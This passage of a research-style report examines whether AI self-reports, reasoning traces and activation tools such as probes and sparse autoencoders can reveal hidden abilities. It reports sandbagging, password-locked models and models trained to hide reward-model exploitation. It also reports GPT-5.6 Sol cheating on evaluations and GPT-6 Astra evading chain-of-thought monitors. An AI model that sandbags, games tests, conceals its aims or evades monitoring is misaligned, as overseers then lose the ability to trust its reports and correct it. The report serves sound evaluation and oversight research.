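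Outsiders can't access the weights of the Claude model that Lindsey used, so the team worked with models whose weights are public. With a choice between "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced the original pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections. They also classified many gaslight trials as injections, though this might be because they had no better option. The researchers then offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" far too often, while Qwen strongly preferred "no intervention". Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original test is not evidence of introspection. They do not conclude that models lack introspection, and they expect that training could teach a model to distinguish injections from manipulated text.

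Lederman and Mahowald found that models can detect that something is off without reliably identifying the injected concept. A model's correct "yes" may depend on the injection even if the concept it then names is a guess. An assessor therefore needs to check each part of a report separately, because a model can be right that something has changed but wrong about the details.

Ferrara altered parts of the computation in eight open models while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, and compared their answers with those from sham trials in which he altered nothing. Over 11,216 paired trials, the answers distinguished real changes from shams no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5007. Yet in two of the models, a simple classifier reading the activations could identify the changes with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, so the activations contained information that didn't reach the answers. Qwen2.5-7B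 always gave the same answer, but its confidence in that answer separated real changes from shams with an AUROC of 0.647. These models had at most 15 billion parameters, so the result doesn't contradict what larger models did in other experiments.

### Tracing the report inside the model

Zou and colleagues responded to the critics with a task that reduces the room for bias or guessing. A prompt contains ten labelled words. The researchers inject a concept vector at one of them or at none, and the model must give the label of the affected word or answer "none". Only its first token counts, so it can't draw on anything it has written. A bias towards "yes" would not help it choose among ten positions. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters named the right position in 44% to 66% of injection trials on average, compared with 10% for random guessing among the positions. They correctly answered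 "none" in 63% to 89% of clean trials. Random vectors of the same size did not work, which suggests that the models were not just detecting a large disturbance.

The researchers then looked for the parts responsible, concentrating on attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. They swapped the outputs of chosen heads between runs with and without an injection. Thirty-two heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two heads in a later layer helped determine which position. In one experiment, the middle-layer heads received outputs from an injection at one word and the later heads received outputs from an injection at another. The model named the word that matched the later heads in about 38% to 40% of trials and the other word in 3% to 5%. This is good evidence for grounding, because changing the internal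 signal changed the report.

This evidence comes from a rather favourable case, though, because Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength of injection that gave the best results and kept the 300 concepts that worked best. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, ran a similar task with nine sentences on the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish every stage of its training. The finished base model located 89.6% of injections at the first layer but only 37.7% at a slightly later layer. Even before the model had been trained, when its weights were random, a simple classifier could locate the injection from its activations 37% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. An injection therefore leaves a trace that is easy to detect even in an untrained network, and a model could learn to detect it without having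 access to anything else about itself.

Atkinson and colleagues studied something closer to an ordinary self-report, with no injections. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing between two washing machines that differ in noise, price and three other attributes. Each character had random hidden weights for the five attributes, and the researchers showed the model only which choices were correct. In a separate conversation, they asked it how heavily it had weighted each attribute. Because the weights were random, the model could not infer them from common sense about washing machines.

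After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices matched the hidden weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its stated weights hardly matched its choices (0.25). By 3,000 steps the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. Smaller models learned to choose just as well but never learned to report their weights accurately, so a model can evidently be good at a task without being able to describe how it does it. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models even ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

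To test whether the accurate reports were grounded, the researchers trained 32 pairs of small adapters on top of the early and late versions. They measured how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and how much to reporting, then compared the two profiles. On a scale where 1 means identical profiles, the similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the adapter on the other task. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the others to recover the same share of the adapter's effect, so their choosing and reporting relied largely on the same weights.

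Here the report and the behaviour do seem to have a common cause, which is about the best evidence of grounding so far. An assessor can't yet use this to test a single model, because the two groups' similarity scores overlap. Some accurate reporters scored low, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that they might be "correct confabulators" that reach the truth by an unrelated route. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* cites a similar finding by Tang and colleagues that accurate reports about an internal signal can rely on other information that happens to accompany it.

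### Reports about ability

None of these experiments asked a model whether it could do a long and difficult task. Kadavath and colleagues came closest, by testing whether models predict their own knowledge better than other models predict it. Binder and colleagues describe the results as mixed but generally positive, in models at about the level of GPT-3.

A model needs more information to predict whether it will succeed than to predict what it will do. It can predict the second letter of its answer from the answer alone, but to predict whether that answer will be right, it would also need the truth, which it can't access directly, as Binder and colleagues point out. Similarly, the success of an agent attacking a network depends on machines it hasn't encountered yet. If self-prediction works by simulation, it also won't work for long tasks. AISI's longer cyber tasks take models tens of millions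 of tokens, and the models in *Looking Inward* already struggled to predict their own output when it was a film review.

Research on whether AI systems have experiences offers tests for self-reports that nobody can check directly, and these tests apply equally well to reports about ability. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) proposes looking for consistent answers across contexts, similar answers from variants of a model, resilience to outside evidence, and internal states that plausibly cause the report. Šekrst asked a model with about a billion parameters whether it was conscious, and it denied this in 23 of 25 attempts. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25.

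An assessor can ask a model "Can you write this exploit?" twice, once as an examiner and once as a colleague planning the week's work. If the answer changes while the tools and budget stay the same, it is weak evidence of what the model can do. A consistent answer is less informative than it looks, because a model trained to deny the ability would also answer consistently. Agreement between variants of a model has the same weakness, because they share most of their training text.

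A better test is to fine-tune a model to gain or lose a skill, say nothing about the change in the prompt, and check whether the model's description of its skill changes too. Binder and colleagues' GPT-4o partly passed such a test for simple behaviour. The model that Yang and colleagues trained on labels alone failed, because its self-assessments did not keep up with the loss of its science skills.

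Privileged access matters less when the assessor has plenty of past results. If a separate predictor trained on those results forecasts as well as the model does, the assessor can use it instead of trusting the model. A self-report is potentially most valuable when no such record exists, for example when a developer has locked an ability behind a password. But if the model predicts itself by simulating its response to the current prompt, then without the password it will simulate a failure and report that it would fail. That report would be accurate and grounded in the model's internal state, but it wouldn't reveal that the model could succeed with the password.

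## Can a model be trained to report abilities and behaviours it would not otherwise disclose?

A model's reports can be accurate and still leave a locked ability hidden. Researchers have therefore trained models to disclose what they have learned, including things that earlier training taught them to hide. Researchers can check these disclosures only if they already know the secrets, so most of these studies begin by giving the models secrets to keep.

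### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one base model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, giving each a known behaviour. One copy brought up tidal pools in any conversation, another added errors when asked to fix spelling, and another downplayed fire risks. Twenty-eight copies were sandbaggers, which answered questions on a certain subject correctly only if the prompt contained a password.

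The researchers then trained a single adapter on many of these copies. At each step they attached it to several copies and asked each one about itself, for example whether it had any unusual characteristics. They adjusted only the adapter, so that each reply came closer to a true description of that copy's behaviour. The questions were mostly general, so the right reply depended on which copy was answering. In a further round, a language model scored the adapter's reports on held-back copies for accuracy, and the researchers trained the adapter to make accurate reports more likely than invented ones.

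Finally, they attached the adapter to other fine-tuned versions of the same base model, whose behaviours it had never been trained to report. They used 56 such models from AuditBench, each trained to have one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An AI agent questioned each model with the help of an auditing tool and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right. Agents using the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best white-box method. A real audit would be harder, because nobody could say which of the ten guesses was correct.

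The reports often described behaviours without their cause. One test model had learned to exploit dozens of flaws in the scoring system used to train it, and to hide this. It admitted 16 of 52 such behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it, but never mentioned the aim that connected them. Nine other models complied with harmful requests written in a cipher. A summary of the adapter's reports identified the failure to refuse in 57.8% of runs, but the reports did not mention the cipher.

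With the adapter, larger models reported their behaviours more accurately. On new behaviours from familiar categories, the share of correct reports rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size. Reports of unfamiliar behaviours were much less accurate, even when the researchers trained adapters for the 14-billion-parameter model on more categories. Correct reports on AuditBench behaviours then rose from 1.9% to only 10.0% before levelling off.

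An assessor will often want to know what a base model could already do before fine-tuning. To test this case, Shenoy and colleagues used a model with a hidden behaviour as the base and trained the adapter on copies of it. With the adapter, 8% to 10% of responses revealed the behaviour, compared with 22% to 26% when they added the same behaviour after training the adapter. They tested two behaviours this way, neither of which had been reported under direct questioning.

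### An independent test

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested an introspection adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked each model 100 questions about itself, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five answers described the target behaviour. For the model without a hidden behaviour, the target was its harmless tendency to give thorough answers.

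The adapter's average hit rate was 39%, but it scored 100% on a model that inserted French phrases into English replies and 0% on one that switched to French entirely. On the second model, at least 99% of the responses confidently described some other behaviour. Changing only the settings used to fine-tune the phrase-inserting model took the adapter from near-perfect to almost useless. An outside assessor may not know which settings a developer used, and so may be unable to predict whether the adapter will work.

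Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method trains a new adapter for each model. They record the model's activations on prompts from its fine-tuning data, subtract its activations on neutral prompts, and treat the resulting pattern as a representation of what the model learned. The adapter keeps this pattern active while the model answers questions about itself. The average hit rate rose to 66%, and the share of responses that described a wrong behaviour fell from 59% to 29%.

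### How much a report of sandbagging is worth

Shenoy and colleagues also tested two sandbagging models from an AISI exercise in which one team trained models to hide abilities and another tried to catch them. The adapter for this test was trained on examples that included the password-locked copies. With it, the two sandbaggers claimed some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that were not sandbagging.

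Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is sandbagging, attaches the adapter, and gets one response that claims sandbagging. Sandbagging models give such a response about 2.1 times as often as other models (33.0 / 15.8). Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 9 by this likelihood ratio gives odds of 2.1 to 9, or a probability of about 19%.

If the response makes no such claim, the ratio is 67.0 / 84.2, or about 0.8, and the probability falls from 10% to about 8%. The lack of a claim from the adapter is therefore very weak evidence that a model is hiding nothing. Similarly, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, holds that no self-report alone can establish that a model lacks deceptive reasoning or hidden objectives.

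Even 19% is a generous estimate, because it assumes that the two percentages are known for sandbaggers and non-sandbaggers in general, but the first comes from only two models. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless fine-tuned versions of Llama 70B for comparison, and they warn that a wider set of models might show more variation. The two sandbaggers may also have shared a feature unrelated to sandbagging with the adapter's training examples, such as the way they were fine-tuned.

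Collecting more responses would not fix this, because they all come from the same model. If that model's fine-tuning happens to make the adapter talk about sandbagging, it affects every response, and the hundredth adds almost no evidence. If 33 of 100 responses claimed sandbagging and the assessor treated all 100 as independent, the combined likelihood ratio would be about 8,000, and the probability of sandbagging would rise from 10% to 99.9%. To avoid this error, the assessor would need to know how much the rate of such claims varies between models, which requires testing more models.

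The content of the claims was mostly wrong too. One model sandbagged in general and the other only on hacking exercises, but a typical response said that the model would get current-events questions wrong unless the prompt included a password. The adapter's training examples had the same format but a different subject. A few responses did describe general sandbagging, which was not among the examples, so the adapter may have detected the model's actual behaviour in those cases. Even from a correct report of sandbagging, an assessor would learn only that the test score was too low, not by how much.

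### Training a model to explain its own computations

Another approach is to train models on questions that an experiment can answer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, revised from a 2025 version), Li, Guo and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" at the end. They recorded whether removing the hint changed the model's answer, and trained the model to predict this. In a second task, the model had to predict how replacing some of its activations with those from a different sentence would affect its output.

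Llama 3.1 8B was trained to make the same predictions about Qwen. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right about both whether the output would change and what the new output would be.

| What the researchers changed | Qwen predicting itself | Llama predicting Qwen | Qwen without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some activations | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| The hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

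Both models had the same kind of training, so Qwen's advantage suggests that it used something about itself. But the advantage may extend to closely related models. In a third task, models described what kind of text activates a particular pattern inside Llama 3.1 8B. That model scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own patterns, while its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 77.0 and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Li and colleagues conclude that the more similar two models' activations are, the better one model can explain the other.

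As in Yang and colleagues' study, the training labels describe the model as it was before training, so they can go out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, reduced this problem for explanations by training Qwen3-8B to explain its original behaviour, with a penalty for behaving differently. Its behaviour still drifted a little. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

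Guo and colleagues also copied activations between runs to see whether the same changes affected both the answer and the explanation. The effects on the answer and on the explanation had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.527 in the one trained without it. This suggests that the model trained with the penalty used much of the same internal processing to answer and to explain.

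These studies covered small changes to a single question, but the same method could also work for questions about ability. For tasks that can be safely run and graded, a developer could ask a model whether it would succeed with ten times the token budget, run the longer attempt, and train the model on the outcome.

### Confessions

In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write a "confession" after their main answer. The reward for an honest confession was separate from the reward for the answer, so a model that had cheated on a task didn't lose task reward by admitting it. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method rarely missed misbehaviour. It also describes self-report fine-tuning, another 2025 method, which trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions and made them more likely to admit hidden aims.

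A confession is about what the model did in its answer, so a model that deliberately failed a test would have something to confess, but one that never attempted the task would not. Even a password-locked model might have nothing to confess if its training simply makes it give wrong answers when the password is missing.

Both methods change the weights that the model uses for its ordinary work. To avoid this, Dietz and colleagues use a separate adapter for honest reviews. The adapter is off while the model answers, then switches on to write a review that ends in "pass" or "fail". They tested it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit made-up biases in a scoring system and to deny doing so. Without the adapter, the model never admitted exploiting them. With it, the reviews flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias and passed 95.3% of those that did not.

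### Access or just the expected words?

Training a model to give true reports about known cases may only teach it what such reports usually look like. The report of a current-events password shows how this can happen. Singh and colleagues had a related concern, and left fine-tuned models out of their main tests of introspection because fine-tuning might give a model a mechanism for one specific task rather than reveal a general ability.

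One control is to have another model review the same outputs. Dietz and colleagues used the original Llama 3.3 70B, which had never learned the made-up biases, and its overall accuracy was 72.2%. However, the original model had not been trained as a reviewer, so the 24-point gap between it and the trained reviewer may partly reflect that training rather than access to the model's internal state. The written reviews are better evidence of access, because some of them named made-up biases, such as a preference for mentioning the populations of countries, that were absent from the reviewer's training data.

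As another control, Kutsyk and Zieliński tested whether reports appear when the behaviour does. They saved the French-switching model at five points in its fine-tuning and trained a reporting adapter for each in the same way. When the model had barely learned to switch, the hit rate was at most 8%. Once it switched reliably, the rate was above 50%. An adapter that only repeated the fine-tuning data should have done equally well at every point.

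*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) also trained Qwen models on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and replies unrelated to honesty, as a control. Alpaca also produced high honesty scores, so the honest examples may not be the reason a model discloses more after honesty training. A version of Alpaca with replies from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had little effect. The original replies may therefore have worked by shifting the models' values.

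The most direct control changes the internal state and checks whether the report changes with it. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report a single internal number, such as the activation of one neuron. After ordinary training, the reports closely matched the true values on new text. The researchers then replaced the neuron's value with a random one while the model was running. For many neurons, especially in later layers, the reports matched the new value no better than chance. The models had learned to infer the number from other information that normally accompanies it, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass.

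They largely fixed this by also replacing values during training and rewarding the model for reporting the replacement. The reports were also more reliable on unfamiliar kinds of text. But the skill did not carry over to any neuron or layer left out of the training. This seriously limits its use to an assessor, who is looking for abilities nobody has listed. Introspection adapters sometimes report behaviours unlike those in their training, but Shenoy and colleagues do not claim this is introspection in Binder and colleagues' strict sense.

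### Who needs the weights

To use an introspection adapter, someone needs the weights of the model being tested and an adapter made for the same base model. Making an adapter requires fine-tuning many copies of that base model. Anyone can do this with openly available models such as Llama, but with a closed model, the developer has to do it or give the assessor the weights. Kutsyk and Zieliński's method also requires the fine-tuning data.

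If the developer attaches the adapter and passes on the reports, the assessor has to trust that it used the right adapter on the right model. Confessions are easier to obtain, since a user can read them in an ordinary chat. But the developer still controls the training, so an assessor can't tell from the chat alone whether a reassuring confession came from a model trained to be honest or one trained to reassure. An assessor with the weights could fine-tune a copy to have a secret ability, then see whether the copy's confessions mention it.

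## What does a model's written reasoning show about what it can do?

A model writes its reasoning trace before its answer and may depend on the trace to reach that answer, whereas it writes a confession afterwards, too late to affect the answer. An assessor who reads the trace can therefore see part of the computation, but how much the assessor sees depends on whether the model needed to write anything down.

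### When the model needs the text

A language model can do only a limited amount of arithmetic before it produces each token. That is enough for an easy sum such as 7 + 8 × 2. For a long calculation the model does better if it writes down intermediate results. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) therefore treats the trace as a scratchpad and not as a story the model tells about its reasoning. (METR is a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.)

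Much of the debate about traces concerns faithfulness, which is whether a trace accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by asking models questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%, according to FoxxeLabs' *Cross-Industry AI Safety Coalition Warns of Shrinking Window for AI Reasoning Oversight*. A commentary, *AI CoT reasoning is often unfaithful*, adds that Claude's traces never mentioned that it had worked out an answer from a piece of code.

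These results count against reading a trace as a full explanation, which many researchers do. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), a paper from Oxford, examined 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought and estimated that 244 of them treated it as a way to interpret models.

But the hints were very easy to use. One reader replied to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* that a model can use such a hint without writing anything, so its failure to mention the hint is little evidence about whether it would leave out harder reasoning. The reader hoped traces would reveal long chains of reasoning, such as a plan to behave well in training to avoid being modified, because a model would have to write them out.

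METR tested this reply in an experiment. It replaced the multiple-choice questions with maths problems that have whole-number answers, so that models couldn't guess, and kept only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. It then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. To measure a clue's difficulty, METR asked the model to solve it without any written reasoning. It called the clue trivial if the model was right at least 99% of the time, and said the clue required reasoning if the model was right at most 1% of the time. All three Anthropic hints that METR copied were trivial for every model it tested.

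METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue required written reasoning. It found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue, and those three may have been labelling errors. METR's standard is looser than Anthropic's. A model that wrote "in a dream I saw I should multiply 8 by 2" and then did the multiplication would pass, because it showed its working even though it made up the dream.

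METR also gave the traces to another model without telling it whether there had been a clue. It identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly classified 96.2% of those that did not. Even when the clues were trivial, it identified 99% of the runs that used them, presumably because a correct answer to a hard problem looks odd without the working. Models usually did not use the clues, so METR used what it calls a "rather unnatural" prompt to make them do so. This weakens the evidence, because the prompt may also have made the models more likely to write about the clues.

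Hint tests have become harder to run as models change. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic's remark that Claude Opus 4 used the hints much less often than earlier models, which left fewer cases to judge. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases, often without mentioning the cue. The researchers count this omission against the models, but it is hard to see why a model should have to mention a cue it may have ignored.

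### Reading a failed run

A model that fails to write a working exploit for a piece of software gets the same score whether it didn't understand the flaw, declined to help, lost its connection to the test machine, or understood the flaw and submitted broken code on purpose. Its written reasoning can often show which of these happened. The reasoning may contain a wrong theory of the flaw, a remark that the request is harmful, repeated notes that a command returned nothing, or a correct exploit that the model then leaves out of its answer.

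The last of these is the most useful to an assessor. If the trace contains the correct exploit, the model can write it, whatever score it received. A trace can also weaken the evidence from a success by showing that the model found the answer key instead of solving the task.

A model's written reasoning can reveal a decision to underperform, or sandbag, even when the attempt fails. The news site Forkast describes a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game a sandbagging evaluation. In about 70% of the samples where it tried this, the model was completely wrong about what was being measured, so its strategy did not suit the test, and someone who saw only the scores could have missed the attempt.

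Traces also help assessors find faults in their own tests. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) asked models to distinguish its test scenarios from records of real use, and they did so accurately when the scenarios involved possible sabotage. In their reasoning, the models often mentioned that the situation was unusually sensitive and high-stakes, which gave the testers a specific fault to fix.

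### What METR did with the traces of GPT-5 and its successors

METR's evaluation of GPT-5, published in August 2025, was an early case of an outside assessor using a model's reasoning traces to support a claim about the limits of its abilities. METR used an AI system to review the traces, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and also detected many cases of cheating. METR chief executive Beth Barnes told Transformer, in *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, that increased access had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than with past models.

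The conclusion also depended on an "assurance checklist", a set of questions OpenAI answered about the model. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what the public version left out, including the specific wording of the checklist and some longer extracts from the traces. He said none of this affected the conclusions, but readers of the public version can't check that.

According to METR's November 2025 report on a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its traces. It also said that it knew of no reason to think the traces were less revealing than METR would assume, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR had not independently verified these statements but assumed they were true.

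Much depends on those assumptions. A developer that penalised a model for writing about sandbagging might get a model that still sandbags but no longer writes about it. Its traces would look the same as those of a model that had never considered sandbagging, and an assessor could not tell the two models apart by reading more traces.

METR's sample was also small, at 81 runs with visible reasoning, and METR hoped to cover its main tests in future. Staff read 30 of the runs and used a monitor based on GPT-5 for the other 51. The monitor flagged seven runs for sandbagging, but all seven were false alarms on manual review. The same kind of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging in an earlier test.

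METR could have found no cases in 51 runs even if the model wrote about sandbagging in up to about 7% of runs. This is a rough estimate at the 95% confidence level, and it assumes that the monitor also catches 79% of real cases and that the runs are independent. METR called its evidence weak and said it was less confident than it would like to be. It relied more on the model's scores, which were in line with those of earlier models and with what OpenAI expected.

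METR separately reviewed failed runs by an earlier version of the model and found that some tasks were ambiguous or assumed tools that the agent didn't have. Leaving out seven such tasks raised METR's estimate of the model's ability by about 28%, although METR warns that reviewing only failures biases this correction upwards.

Outsiders gained broader access to traces in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models. In June, METR (2026) received raw reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release, but still could not measure its abilities reliably. The model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same software, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability varied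 more than twentyfold depending on whether cheating counted as failure or success.

METR nevertheless found the visible misbehaviour reassuring. OpenAI had avoided training against the chain of thought, and had noticed and reported the problems, so METR thought OpenAI would probably notice worse ones. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. It said an ordinary test before release cannot rule this out, and that doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports Apollo's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. This finding is ambiguous in the same way.

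### Measuring monitorability

An assessor may not need a trace to be faithful in every detail, as long as it contains enough to reveal the behaviour being assessed. Researchers call this property monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes three kinds of monitorability test that Guan and colleagues at OpenAI developed in 2025. In each, a separate monitor reads the trace without seeing the final answer.

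An intervention test changes the input, for example by adding a hint, and checks whether the monitor can see the effect in the reasoning. A process test checks whether the reasoning reveals the steps needed to solve a task, such as the theorems used in a math problem. In an outcome-property test, the monitor predicts some feature of the final response. The score for this test is the geometric mean of the share of positive cases the monitor catches and the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 40% scores 60%, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no negative cases.

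In an intervention test, a model that gives the hinted answer might have given it without the hint, as *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that allows for this. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 80% of runs with the hint and 20% without it. The hint accounts for at least 60 of those 80 percentage points, or 75% of the hinted answers. If the monitor attributes 60% of the hinted answers to the hint, its score is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8. Scores are capped at 1. The score ignores false alarms, so a monitor that attributes every answer to the hint scores 1.

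### OpenAI's statement on GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it wrote there. Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial" and reports lower monitorability at most output lengths.

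*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the card on two kinds of tests. In adversarial tests, where OpenAI pushed Astra to avoid detection, the model could sometimes evade the monitors, including when it was sandbagging. OpenAI stresses that its concern comes largely from these tests, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. But monitorability also decreased in the standard tests, where nobody encouraged the model to hide anything. Finding nothing suspicious in Astra's traces is therefore weaker evidence than finding nothing in Sol's.

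OpenAI had seen no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and inferred that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is close to METR's argument that a model can't easily leave out steps it needs to write. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* also defends written reasoning against the older experiments. In one 2023 experiment, a biasing feature in the question changed the answer without appearing in the written reasoning. This shows that a question can affect the answer in other ways than through the written reasoning, but the answer may still depend heavily on that reasoning.

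The argument depends on the limit on what a model can do without writing, and that limit can change. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. A model that can compute more between tokens needs to write less. Several experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

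### What a clean trace establishes

In a clean trace, the model appears to make an honest attempt, and there is no sign of refusal, broken tools or deliberate failure. Such a trace is most informative when the task requires long written reasoning and the assessor has reason to believe the developer didn't train the model to tidy up its traces. The assessor can then see where the attempt went wrong, and a specific mistake is better evidence of inability than a score of zero. The mistake also suggests what to try next. If the model fails because it misunderstands one network protocol, the assessor can explain the protocol and run the test again.

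A model can sandbag without writing out a decision to do so. A password-locked model may answer wrongly out of habit, with mistaken but sincere-looking reasoning that never mentions the password. The monitor's 79% catch rate doesn't apply to such a model, because it comes from examples in which the sandbagging was visible in the reasoning. If only half of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's decisions to sandbag had left any readable text, METR's 51 runs would have been compatible with sandbagging in about 14% of runs instead of 7%.

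Even a completely faithful trace describes only one attempt, so it can't show that the model would also get stuck under other conditions.

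## What can be read from a model's activations without asking it?

A model can do some of its work without writing it in its reasoning trace, but it computes activations for every token it processes. Researchers have several tools for turning these numbers into something a person can read. The outputs range from a probe's single score to the paragraphs a natural language autoencoder writes, and more detailed outputs are harder to check.

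### Probes

A probe takes in an activation, usually a list of several thousand numbers from one layer of the model at one token. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score. To train it, researchers collect activations from inputs they have labelled, such as true and false statements, and adjust the weights until the scores match the labels. The probe can then score any new input, but only for the property that was labelled.

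Probes can work on cases unlike their training examples. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues recorded a model's activations on the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" or by "no", and used the difference between the average activations for the two answers as the probe's weights. The probe distinguished triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, although its training examples included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues think this worked because the activations for the two kinds of input were very far apart. Other hidden behaviours may not produce such distinct activations.

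A probe can score well on information that the model doesn't use. In amnesic probing, researchers test for use by removing the information from the activation and checking whether the model behaves differently. If it does, the model was probably using the information, but if it doesn't, the model may still be using a second copy elsewhere. A complex probe can also score well by fitting accidental patterns, so researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels for comparison. If it gets 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, the 90% is very little evidence that the activation contains the information.

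A probe's poor score is even less conclusive. Barez and colleagues warn that low accuracy does not show that the information is absent, because the probe may be too simple to extract it. The information could also be in another layer. An assessor also has to know what to look for, such as a sign of sandbagging or knowledge of a particular chemical.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation as a sum of "features", patterns from a large dictionary it has learned, without needing a question. It is trained to keep the sum close to the original activation while using only a few features at a time. The output is a list of active features and their strengths. The features have no names, so a person or another model has to look at the texts that activate each one most strongly and work out what it represents.

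An SAE can only detect features that are in its dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes using SAEs to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Researchers had earlier trained it to exploit made-up biases in a scoring system, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to conceal that it was doing so. An SAE trained on general text had features for individual habits, including putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

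SAEs can also help to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, but the comparison may not show whether the original model already had an ability. Barez and colleagues caution that a feature may look new only because fine-tuning changed how the model represents it. Even if the original model appears to lack a feature, it may have other representations that could produce the same behaviour.

### Activation oracles

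An activation oracle is a language model that takes one or more of another model's activations and a question about them, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and answers in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about the instructions in the other model's prompt, and others were yes-or-no questions about the text it was reading. In the remaining examples, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the point where the activations came from.

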